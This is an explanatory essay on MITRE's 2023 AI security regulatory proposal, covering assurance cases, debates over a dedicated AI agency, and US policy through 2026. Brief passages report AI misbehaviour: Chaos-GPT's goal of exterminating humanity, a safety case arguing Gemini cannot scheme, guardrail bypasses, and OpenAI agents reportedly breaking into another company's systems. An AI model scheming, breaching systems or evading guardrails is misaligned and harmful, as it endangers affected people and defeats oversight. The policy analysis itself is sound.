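# MITRE's 2023 paper "A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security"

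## The paper, its authors and its three categories of AI

MITRE's *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023) is a 13-page proposal for how the United States should regulate the security of artificial intelligence (AI). It mainly argues that sector regulators, government bodies that each oversee one industry, should cover AI in their own industries. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, would handle AI in medical devices. The authors opposed two other ideas then under discussion: a single new federal agency that would regulate or license AI across all industries, and a limit on compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI model.

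MITRE is a private non-profit company with about 10,000 employees and no owners or shareholders. According to MITRE's *Our Story*, it began in 1958 by giving engineering advice to the US Air Force. It now operates six federally funded research and development centres, which give agencies long-term technical advice. The government pays for such centres but does not control them. According to a MITRE factsheet (2025), the country has only 42 of them, and by law they may not manufacture products or compete with industry. MITRE may not lobby.

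Five MITRE employees wrote the paper. Charles Clancy headed MITRE Labs and was chief futurist, and had earlier been a professor of cybersecurity at Virginia Tech. Douglas Robbins was vice president of engineering in MITRE Labs. Ozgur Eris directed its centre for AI and autonomy, which had more than 200 engineers and scientists. Lashon Booker was a senior principal scientist with a long publication record in machine learning. Katie Enos came from the government relations team and had spent almost two decades on Capitol Hill, more than half of them as chief of staff to a member of Congress. MITRE released the paper on 14 June 2023, according to *MITRE releases AI security paper* in Intelligence Community News.

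Washington had only just begun to debate AI when MITRE published its paper. OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022, and by January it had 100 million monthly users, as Chow (2023) reported in TIME. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments for at least six months. Chief executives of technology companies went to the White House in early May, and on 16 May a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In the transcript, published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Lindsey Graham asks whether an agency should be able to issue and revoke licences for AI tools, and Altman agrees. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed about the agency. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI and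 pointed out that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields. Congress still showed no immediate sign of writing sweeping rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* (2023). A month later, MITRE sided with Montgomery.

As their sample of the ideas in circulation, the MITRE authors took seven recommendations from the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief published on 12 April. The Institute wanted governments to do the following:

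- require third-party audits and certification of certain AI systems
- regulate access to compute
- establish capable national AI agencies
- establish liability for harm that AI causes
- prevent and track leaks of AI models
- spend more on technical safety research
- develop standards for identifying and managing AI-generated content

MITRE granted that some ideas of this kind had merit but warned that others could limit competition, weaken American leadership or impose controls without knowledge of the sector concerned. It rejected compute limits and a single agency. Like the Institute, it wanted public money for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and on the detection of fake content. The Institute would make developers of general-purpose AI strictly liable, which means liable without proof of fault, whereas MITRE wrote mostly about punishing whoever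 misuses a system. None of the paper's thirteen recommendations deals with leaked models.

### How the authors divided up AI

The authors analyzed AI in terms of vulnerabilities, threats and risks, as security engineers do with any system. A vulnerability is a weakness. A threat is someone or something that exploits the weakness, on purpose or by accident, and the risk is the damage that may follow to human life, health, property or the environment. For example, if a model learns from data on the open internet, its dependence on that data is a vulnerability. A person who plants false examples there is a threat, and the risk is the harm that follows if the model then makes a bad decision in an important setting. Under this scheme, a regulator can remove the weakness, deter the attacker or limit the damage.

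The authors thought public debate lumped too many technologies together under the word "AI" for this analysis to work, so they split AI into three categories according to how it appears in use.

AI as a subsystem is AI built into a larger system as one component. MITRE's examples are face recognition in photos uploaded to the cloud and software that allocates resources in 5G networks. An attacker can corrupt the data the component learns from or feed it inputs designed to fool it. The authors thought ordinary testing and cybersecurity could mostly deal with the rest of the system, but the AI component might bring new weaknesses that researchers had barely explored. Even so, they were most confident about this category, because a decade of research on AI assurance (work throughout a system's life that gives justified confidence that it functions with acceptable risk) was by then turning into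 industry practice.

AI as human augmentation lets people, well-meaning or not, do more and work faster. Examples include a pathologist who uses AI to find more cancer cells and a hacker who uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to search for flaws in software. In this category, the authors worried mainly about hacking and propaganda. A language model could process large amounts of data about a computer network and propose the steps most likely to break into it, and they thought such systems could be in use in active cyber conflict before the end of 2023. Skilled hackers and military information units could already produce believable fakes for propaganda. Language models would let everyone else do the same and let the professionals work on a larger scale. The authors expected more hacking and propaganda, but did not regard either as new.

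AI with agency pursues goals and acts by itself. The first example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme and came to light in 2010. Stuxnet is a weak example because it followed logic that its makers had written in advance, and the authors conceded that it used no language model and that its autonomy was modest by modern standards. Auto-GPT, a program that attracted attention in the spring of 2023, fits much better. A user gave it a goal in plain language, and it used OpenAI's GPT-4 model to divide the goal into smaller tasks, which it carried out using the internet. Chaos-GPT was a version of Auto-GPT with the goal of exterminating humanity. The authors also discussed whether a system like this might arrive at a harmful sub-task without anyone asking for it. They did not rule that out, but suggested that it might not matter much if people were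 going to build things like Chaos-GPT on purpose.

Because the categories describe uses, one model can belong to all three. GPT-4 is a subsystem when a company builds it into hospital software, an augmentation when a fraudster uses it to draft phishing emails, and the engine of an autonomous agent when it runs inside Auto-GPT. A regulator who works from these categories examines a model in use and has no obvious point at which to examine it earlier, the stage that mattered most to people who wanted licences.

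### One priority for each category

MITRE paired each of the three categories with each of the three terms of its risk analysis and marked one pairing per category as the most urgent. For AI as a subsystem, the priority is to reduce vulnerabilities by improving the approaches that each industry already has. For AI as human augmentation, the priority is to limit threats by penalising people who misuse AI. These penalties depend on auditability, which means keeping records that let an investigator establish who used an AI system and for what. For AI with agency, the priority is to reduce risks by hardening critical infrastructure and enabling safe research.

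The last pairing makes sense once the reasoning behind it is clear. A malicious AI agent can get into a control system only through the same interfaces and flaws that a human intruder would use, so the defender should fix those whoever the intruder turns out to be. (One could just as well call this reducing vulnerabilities, only in the infrastructure instead of in the AI. The scheme is tidier than the analysis underneath it.)

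The thirteen recommendations follow the same division. Seven concern AI as a subsystem. Most of these are about the evidence of safety that regulators should demand and the analysis they should keep doing, and one is that existing rules for each industry should come first. Three concern AI as human augmentation and would require auditability, scale penalties with harm, and give outsiders enough of a view into AI applications to catch deliberate misuse. The remaining three concern AI with agency and propose infrastructure plans that allow for the speed and scale of AI attacks, federal money for alignment research, and laws that distinguish careful researchers from bad actors.

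More than half of the recommendations therefore concern the category that the authors thought people understood best. That category is also where their preference for sector regulators is easiest to apply, since medical devices and aircraft already have regulators. The three recommendations on human augmentation do not name a body to enforce them.

### Categories of use, with no risk tiers

MITRE's paper sorts AI into three categories by how it is used, not by how dangerous it is. A model that tags faces in holiday photos and a model that helps to steer a car are both subsystems. AI with agency is not the top of a risk scale either, because the authors expected autonomous AI to be a less likely source of harm in the near term than people with AI tools. The European Union's AI Act, still a draft in June 2023, did sort AI by level of risk. It outlawed some uses and, as the Future of Life Institute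 described the draft, required "high-risk" systems to pass a conformity assessment before deployment.

MITRE (2023) had already used the same three categories on 9 June, five days before the paper's release, in a filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that had asked for advice on AI accountability. In both documents, MITRE justified the categories on the grounds that threats and risks, and the means of dealing with them, differ with the way AI appears in use.

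MITRE came closest to grading in three proposals. The authors wanted regulated industries, particularly those with higher risks, to plan how they would apply the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued this voluntary guidance on finding and managing the risks of AI systems in January 2023. The authors also wanted penalties for deliberate misuse to rise with the harm done. Finally, they wanted research on autonomous AI to take place in safe environments, under guidelines similar to biosafety levels, the graded containment rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. MITRE repeated the biosafety comparison a year later in *Assuring AI Security and Safety Through AI Regulation* (2024), a memo for the next presidential administration. MITRE did not define the levels in either document or explain how to decide which AI research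 belongs in each.

The missing scale probably matters little in a regulated industry, because the sector regulator often has its own. The FDA, for instance, sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A general-purpose chatbot has no such regulator to provide one.

### MITRE's interests and its answer

MITRE works with the kind of agencies that the paper would strengthen. MITRE lists the sponsors of its six centres, which include the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA. NIST is also a sponsor, and the authors wanted every regulated industry to respond to NIST's framework. The local news site FFXnow put MITRE's revenue at $2.37 billion as of December 2023 and described its business as research and development support for the federal government. In April 2025, MITRE expected to lay off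 442 people in Virginia after the Trump administration cut some of its contracts, as JoJack reported in *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees* (2025).

The paper also recommends MITRE's own tools. It cites ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, and ATLAS, a similar catalogue of attacks on AI systems, as examples of the information sharing that regulators should promote. For defending infrastructure, it cites CALDERA, which automates security tests, then calls for more research funding for such capabilities. Its example of how the public could help to spot misuse of AI is SQUINT, which MITRE's *Social Listening* describes as a crowdsourced app for reporting misinformation about COVID-19. The paper credits one further model, a programme in which airlines pool safety data, to the FAA. But MITRE helped to launch that programme and has been its analytic arm throughout, according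 to McCollum in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*.

MITRE answers such doubts by pointing to its legal position. In the filing of 9 June, it stated that it may not lobby, does not develop or sell commercial products, has no owners or shareholders and does not compete with industry. It said its staff could therefore work "with no political or commercial pressures to influence our decision making". Federal procurement rules also require centres like MITRE's to operate objectively and independently and to be free from organisational conflicts of interest. In the paper, MITRE mentioned its federally funded centres in one sentence and did not name their sponsors.

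## What the paper asks of AI in regulated industries

The seven recommendations on AI as a subsystem are based on AI assurance, the work of justifying confidence in a system throughout its life. MITRE's definition requires that the system operate effectively, meeting its functional requirements and producing valid outputs, and that the risks to its stakeholders be acceptable. Those risks may concern safety, security, equity, reliability, interpretability, robustness, privacy or governability, depending on where people use the system. The definition is much broader than the security in the paper's title, and it sets no threshold for acceptable risk.

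### What each recommendation would require

"A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security" recommended that an AI component meet every rule that already applies to software in the system around it, since the component is itself software. If a regulator requires certain reviews and tests for the code in a train's brakes, an AI component in those brakes would need the same reviews and tests. The developer would also have to meet AI-specific requirements drawn from validated assurance frameworks. The paper argued that these were necessary because AI software lacked testing standards and widely accepted development practices, and because its behaviour depends on training data. For the same reasons, the AI-specific requirements were still mostly a plan in 2023.

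Regulated industries would then plan how to apply the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. An industry that found the framework insufficient could name an alternative. MITRE saw these plans as a first step towards finding out where binding rules might eventually be necessary. It set no deadline, and did not say who would receive the plans or who would write one for an industry with hundreds of companies.

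"A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security" says regulation would also have to cover the interactions between components, with separate testing standards for them. This requirement draws on experience with safety-critical software, where bad interactions cause accidents much more often than the failure of one part does. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also argues in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* that making every component reliable cannot prevent accidents among components that have not failed. For example, a camera's image compression and a vision model may both work exactly as designed, yet the compression may erase fine detail that the model needs.

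"A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security" generally favours existing rules and proposes two continuing duties for sector regulators. The first is to keep analysing individual uses of AI. Regulators would work out which factors should drive decisions about each use, write rules to fit it, and revisit them as the technology changes. The aim is to avoid one inflexible rule for everything, and the paper suggests that regulators might need AI themselves to keep up.

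The other duty is to promote trusted sharing of information. The paper calls for a common vocabulary that links the features of a use to the harms that may follow and the measures that work against them. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, does this for attacks, and the paper suggests that regulators might eventually base certificates on such a catalogue. It also cites Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), the FAA's data-sharing programme, as a possible guide. Airlines can learn from a near miss at another airline, but only if that airline trusts the programme enough to report it.

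A catalogue of attacks is not enough, because AI often fails with no attacker involved. MITRE recognised this in its 2024 memo and listed bias and gradual loss of performance among the causes. It asked the next administration to support a newly established AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The center would work alongside a national database like ATLAS, where companies could report real incidents anonymously.

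### Assurance cases and model cards

The most demanding recommendation is that regulation should require an assurance case before anyone deploys an AI component. The authors argued that good practice, standards and testing are all necessary but do not add up to a guarantee, so somebody has to tie them together. An assurance case does so in three parts:

- The claim states that the system has a certain property in a certain setting.
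- The evidence consists of test results, analyses and records.
- The argument explains why this evidence is enough to establish the claim.

A model card describes a model and the limits of its intended use. MITRE counted model cards among the good practices that industry was adopting, but wanted assurance cases to go further. A card might report that a model is right 99% of the time and leave readers to decide whether that is good enough. An assurance case must include an argument that 99% is good enough for the particular job, which gives critics a specific claim to challenge.

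Suppose a railway wants a vision model to find cracks in its track, using a camera mounted on a train. (The numbers here are invented.) The claim is that on main lines, in dry weather and daylight, the model misses at most 1% of cracks longer than 10 millimetres.

For evidence, engineers run the model on 3,000 images of cracks that human inspectors have confirmed, taken in those conditions. The model misses 18 of them, or 0.6%, so the engineers can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 0.9%. They also build a monitor that compares each new image with the training images and sends unfamiliar ones to a human inspector. In trials, the monitor catches 97% of images with snow, glare or dirt on the lens.

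The argument connecting these results to the claim is that the miss rate will stay below 1% because the test images resemble what the camera will see in service, and the monitor will send any image that differs from them to a person. MITRE sketched a similar case for machine learning, with a stated range of performance for a given range of inputs and a mechanism that raises an alert when the data no longer fit.

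In autumn, trains crush fallen leaves into a dark film on the rails. The film hides cracks, but to the monitor it looks like an ordinary rail in shade. If one crack in five lies under the film and the model misses 10% of those, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 0.6% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.5%. The claim is now false, even though every test result is still correct. The argument failed because it assumed that the monitor would recognise any condition that mattered. Someone writing a model card could have reported the 0.6% without stating that assumption.

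In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) distinguishes two ways to attack such an argument. An engineer undercuts it by pointing out before launch that nobody tested the monitor on leaves. The evidence then no longer supports the claim, though the claim may still be true. An inspector rebuts the claim itself by going out and measuring a miss rate of 2.5%.

### Leveson's objections

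The MITRE paper cites two works in support of assurance cases. One of them, Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), is an odd choice because it argues against making safety cases the basis of American regulation. Leveson took up the subject after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when she advised the presidential commission and many people were proposing safety cases as the remedy. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, she confirms that she wrote the 2011 paper to oppose such regulation and summarises her reasons. The MITRE paper mentions none of her objections.

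A difference in terms does not resolve the problem with the citation. In the 2011 paper, Leveson uses "assurance case" as the general term and "safety case" for an argument that a system is safe. MITRE's assurance cases may also cover privacy or reliability, but when they concern safety, they are safety cases in her sense.

Leveson's first objection is confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and she thought reviewers had the same bias. She considered most of the published safety cases she had seen incorrect. She preferred prescriptive regulation, in which the rules set the procedure. In a second post the next day, she argued that a company following a required process cannot choose which information to show the regulator.

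Leveson also doubted that regulators could judge the arguments, because no official can be an expert in every method an applicant might choose. She recalled a European regulator who accepted companies' probability estimates because the systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. When she asked how they could tell whether the estimates were even reasonable, he had no answer. A regulator assessing a large neural network would probably have the same difficulty.

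Staff numbers were a further problem. By her figures, Norway had about 100 specialists checking 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She also found few objective studies of whether safety cases work better than other kinds of regulation, and noted that civil aviation, which had one of the best safety records, relied on prescriptive rules.

The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review, said in a speech that the outsourced safety case produced a lot of paperwork declaring the aircraft safe but missed obvious risks. He called this "paper safety". His review recommended renaming such documents "Risk Cases".

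### The defenders' reply

Wilkinson answered Leveson point by point in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, written in 2011 and revised in 2014. He had worked on Britain's safety case rules for offshore oil after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform. He accepted that rigorous evidence was lacking, since it is hard to prove that a document prevented a disaster. But he found no source for Leveson's statement that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases had suffered much higher accident rates. He also cited a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the British rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. That is fairly weak evidence, because Vectra reviewed perceived benefits and did not measure accidents.

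Wilkinson made a better argument in reply to Leveson, who had cited the US Navy's submarine safety programme as a success without safety cases. He said that one organisation runs a few classes of submarine, so detailed rules can cover them all, whereas almost every oil platform has its own design. AI products are surely closer to the platforms. A regulator could not write a detailed procedure for every model in every medical device, so it would have to let companies make some of the safety argument themselves.

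Wilkinson largely agreed with Leveson about confirmation bias. His remedy was a regulator that challenges each case rigorously, and he thought British and Australian regulators had higher status and pay than American ones. This reply works less well for MITRE's proposal than for Britain. "A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security" acknowledges that existing American regulators would "need to beef up their AI expertise", so it proposed assurance cases before those regulators had the expertise to review them.

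Safety cases and prescriptive rules can also go together. Les Chambers, an engineer on the same mailing list, had written the safety case for part of an underground railway. The standards prescribed both the engineering process and the safety case, which set out what the team had planned, what it had done and the evidence. Leveson replied that she did not object to a final report of that kind. She opposed regimes in which the company decides how to reach the goal. MITRE's proposal would keep the ordinary software rules in force and add an assurance case. Her objections therefore apply much more to relying on the assurance case than to asking for one.

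Hawkins accepted that safety cases could suffer from confirmation bias, be written after the design was finished, or amount to mere paperwork, and he proposed a better way of writing them. Haddon-Cave had also concluded that a properly prepared case would have saved the Nimrod, which Hawkins took as a reason to improve practice. In his method, developers stop after each step of the argument to look for counter-arguments and contrary evidence. Independent reviewers then examine the result, and the developers update it when the system changes. He illustrated the method with an insulin pump, whose three main hazards are low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The method is sensible, but the illustration doesn't show that it reduces accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conceded that there was little empirical evidence of the benefits of safety cases.

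### Safety cases for frontier models

Researchers have since applied the idea to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues proposed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough, for both self-regulation and government regulation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

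Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, thought work on AI safety cases had adopted the term but left out much of the practice behind it. In most AI safety cases, the argument is that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. In aerospace, they wrote, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and not crashing in tests is only part of the argument. The MITRE paper has a milder version of this problem. It defines assurance as covering the whole life of a system, but the only stage at which it calls for an assurance case is before deployment.

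*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a real safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both an understanding of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one.

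Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised its clear structure but found that it did not define "severe harm". They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. Their most serious objection was to the premise about stealth, since software can cause great damage without it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of mistaken orders, but that is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike example counts. The weak point was an assumption that linked the tests to the claim, and better test scores would not have fixed it.

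The review of a single published case took about four months of one person's full-time work, with little help from the developer. A regulator with hundreds of products to approve would soon face Leveson's staffing problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent auditors with secure access to companies' confidential information, partly so that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise. That would add reviewers, but they would not necessarily be better. The failings Haddon-Cave listed in the military's safety cases included routine outsourcing to industry and audits that checked only the process.

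### Who judges, what passes and what follows a failure

"A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security" does not specify who would judge an assurance case. According to the paper, the case should convince "stakeholders", and elsewhere it lists defining assurance requirements for each application and overseeing compliance among the needs of AI governance. The sector regulator would presumably judge the case, but the paper does not specify whether the regulator would have to approve it before deployment or could simply keep it on file. The paper also gives no standard for passing and no procedure for a system that fails in service.

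MITRE filled part of this gap in a 2024 memo, which proposed a required process with four steps: discover what assurance a use needs, characterise and prioritise the risks, evaluate them, and manage them. The people responsible for a system would repeat these steps throughout its life and build the NIST framework into them. The process would have to produce an "AI Assurance Plan", which sets out the technical and management work needed to achieve and maintain assurance. The people responsible would have to update the plan whenever they discovered a new problem. MITRE wanted the administration to begin issuing directives for the process within its first 100 days, and suggested a network of assurance laboratories to support each sector.

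This is an improvement on a document due once, before deployment. But the memo does not mention assurance cases, which argue that the work listed in a plan was enough. It also does not specify who would approve a plan or what level of risk would be acceptable. Under the 2024 process, the railway would have to add the leaf film to its plan, but the memo would not require it to stop using the model in the meantime.

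## Existing regulators or a new AI agency: the argument and its reception

MITRE argued against a single AI agency in one paragraph. It said that AI is already part of most technology, or soon will be, so an AI agency would help regulate almost everything and would repeat much of what other agencies do. MITRE thought that regulating AI at the point where it enters a regulated industry would involve less duplication and be easier to scale. The regulators there would need more AI expertise, but they would already know the industry. MITRE did not object to licences, provided that a regulator with this knowledge issued them.

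The argument relies on a premise from elsewhere in the paper, that the setting where people use an AI component matters as much as the software. A vision model that misses one person in a hundred is good enough to count shoppers but far too unreliable to spot pedestrians for a car. Each industry's rules already cover many questions about performance, oversight and legal responsibility. MITRE expected these rules to need additions where AI raised particular concerns, such as a requirement to monitor systems after deployment.

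MITRE also assumed, without saying so, that a medical regulator can learn about AI more easily than an AI agency can learn about medicine. Two critics of AI licensing defended this assumption in a commentary for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organisation. They accepted that collecting technical knowledge of AI in one place might have some advantage. But they argued that deciding whether and how to regulate a particular use takes policy expertise, which dozens of agencies already have, and that an agency with power over every use of AI would have to become a miniature version of the whole government.

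### The case for a dedicated body

In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted in Brookings' June 2023 commentary *The three challenges of AI regulation*. Because the need for a licence would depend on what a model can do, the agency could examine a model before any hospital or bank had bought it.

Brookings also wanted a specialist agency, mainly because AI changes quickly and the existing agencies work under laws from the industrial era. It did not think every problem needed one, since fraud and discrimination are illegal with or without AI, and four federal bodies, including the Federal Trade Commission, had already announced that they would apply existing law to them. Brookings saw two gaps: online harms that nobody had regulated effectively before AI, such as the loss of privacy, and unknown harms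 that AI itself might bring.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington non-profit, published the fullest comparison, its *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), in the same month as MITRE's paper. The memo starts from a position close to MITRE's, that AI should be governed by sector and by outcome. It then sets out the advantages of a standalone agency. Such an agency would gather expertise and institutional memory in one place and have a view across overlapping jurisdictions. Because AI would be its main job, the work would be less likely to be neglected than at an agency with older duties. The agency would set common rules for identifying high-consequence uses, receive AI tools for review and send each one to the right sector regulator. MITRE's objection about duplication has less force against this design, because it leaves much of the detailed work to sector regulators.

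General-purpose models are the strongest reason for a dedicated body. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a railway all build products on the same flawed model. Three regulators, each with its own small AI staff, would have to find the flaw separately, a form of duplication that MITRE did not count, and none of them would be responsible for the model itself.

MITRE itself gave a reason to think the job would be manageable. Training a large language model from scratch cost millions of dollars, so only a few companies could do it, and MITRE noted that the government could make meaningful progress by dealing with a handful of them. It still advised against rules aimed only at big technology companies, because open-source work was giving smaller firms access to AI. That supports watching the smaller firms as well, but it is a weak reason for having nobody examine the largest models.

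### Cost and capture

According to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a new agency would cost the most and take the longest to set up because it could not share another department's lawyers, personnel office or computers. With two rounds of review, the second might also become a formality. The agency could not impose one standard on the whole government, because some regulators are executive agencies and others are independent commissions, and neither kind can compel the other. A central body would therefore have to rely partly on voluntary cooperation.

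The other common objection is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. The Federalist Society commentary warned that leading AI companies would help write the first rules and would gain from raising their rivals' costs. It also argued that regulators of a single industry are the most likely to be captured, because they and the industry both want to avoid disruption. But MITRE's preferred regulators also oversee single industries, so the objection applies to them as well as to a new agency.

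Brookings, whose donors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, agreed that licences protect companies that already have them, and thought it unsurprising that dominant AI companies liked the idea. It still wanted a new agency, but one that did not rely mainly on licences. The agency would identify a problem and set a deadline for a group from industry, government and civil society to draft a code of conduct. It would then approve the code or edit it line by line, and enforce it. Brookings cited as one precedent the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, which works under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

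The memo's staffing options also complicate the question of MITRE's own interests. Under one option, a federally funded research centre would review AI tools, whether the regulator was new or existing. MITRE runs six such centres. The memo did not say who would run the centre, but a new AI agency could plausibly have brought MITRE work too.

### Does the danger lie in the use or in the model?

Most of this disagreement is about whether the danger lies in how people use AI or in the model itself. If a diagnostic program misses tumours, the harm depends on the patients, the doctors and the treatment, and a health regulator is best placed to judge it. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it is dangerous whoever has it, even if no industry has adopted it, and a sector regulator's approval process would not stop someone who stole a copy.

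Clancy came close to making this distinction himself. In an article adapted from the paper for Federal Times in July 2023, he called existing regulators the best equipped to evaluate AI as a component of an engineered system. He wrote that language models with humanlike behaviour required "a different approach". He proposed holding the people who misuse them responsible, securing the infrastructure they might attack, and carefully regulating the interfaces that connect AI to such infrastructure. None of these proposals gives anyone the job of examining a powerful model before its release. MITRE's case against a single agency is therefore strong for AI as a subsystem, but it does not settle who should oversee frontier models.

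### The FDA as a test

MITRE's example of a sector regulator was the FDA, which it thought should extend its "Software as a Medical Device" rules to AI-enabled software in healthcare. These rules cover software that has a medical purpose but isn't part of a physical device, such as a program that looks for signs of a stroke in a scan. The FDA had begun regulating AI-enabled software years earlier. In 2018 it authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image, and by late 2022 its public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 500 entries. In January 2025 the agency said it had authorised more than 1,000.

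The FDA also adapted its procedures to AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a significant change to a device, which is awkward if engineers want to retrain a model in it. At the end of 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve plans for future changes, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI software. The manufacturer specifies the changes, the tests each must pass and the risks involved. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Judging such a plan takes knowledge of both medicine and AI, so the FDA's handling of these plans is good evidence for MITRE's view. The number of authorised devices is weaker evidence, because it measures the FDA's activity rather than patient safety.

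The example applies only to products intended for medical use, because the FDA's authority depends on intended use. A person with chest pain may trust a general-purpose chatbot as much as any medical device, but the chatbot is not necessarily a medical device if its developer offers it for general use and makes no medical claims for it.

### What policymakers chose

Several states have passed laws that regulate developers directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of large frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large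 frontier developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). All three laws apply regardless of the industry in which a model is used, contrary to MITRE's approach.

The federal government's approach was at first closer to MITRE's. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for assessing frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. The order also divided the work among existing bodies, requiring the Treasury, the National Security Agency and two cybersecurity offices to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. MITRE had also wanted existing agencies to share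 information about threats.

The same month, the Commerce Department reportedly told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. Mills wrote that researchers had found ways around the models' safety guardrails. If the report is right, an existing agency used an existing power, as MITRE would have wanted, but applied it to the models themselves. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) had called the administration's framework a "de facto" licensing system. The government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

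The U.S. Congress has considered a dedicated AI office more than once. A Senate bill in the 118th Congress, which ended in January 2025, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to put the Commerce Department's AI standards centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

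Three Republicans and three Democrats then sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as introduced on 23 July 2026. As introduced, the bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire independent assessors licensed by the Under Secretary. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer used it only internally. Catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon and so contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A provisional suspension order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with penalties of up to $10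 million per violation per day.

The office would be a central regulator for frontier models, and no other federal body could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But it would not be the licensing agency that MITRE opposed, because developers would not need permission for each model and the office would not regulate every use of AI. The bill also separates regulation of models from regulation of their use. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risks, but could keep regulating the companies and people who use AI. MITRE's approach would therefore still apply to the use of AI.

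A more practical criticism of the bill is that the new post appears in a single line of the definitions, with no funding or special hiring authority (*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, 2026). An earlier draft would have given the Commerce Department's AI centre $100 million a year for three years. A central office needs money and experts as much as a sector regulator does. In August, one sponsor sought to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

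FINRA came up again in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on it. The White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States, which would make the process much like Altman's licence. The body would test models before they reached any of the industries that MITRE had in mind, though it could be called a sector regulator for the AI industry itself.

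The article, by two writers from the Council and one from Brookings, raised concerns about industry funding, which it compared to the system in which bond issuers paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It also said that few people could test frontier models and that they increasingly worked for private companies. That shortage would make it harder still to staff dozens of sector regulators.

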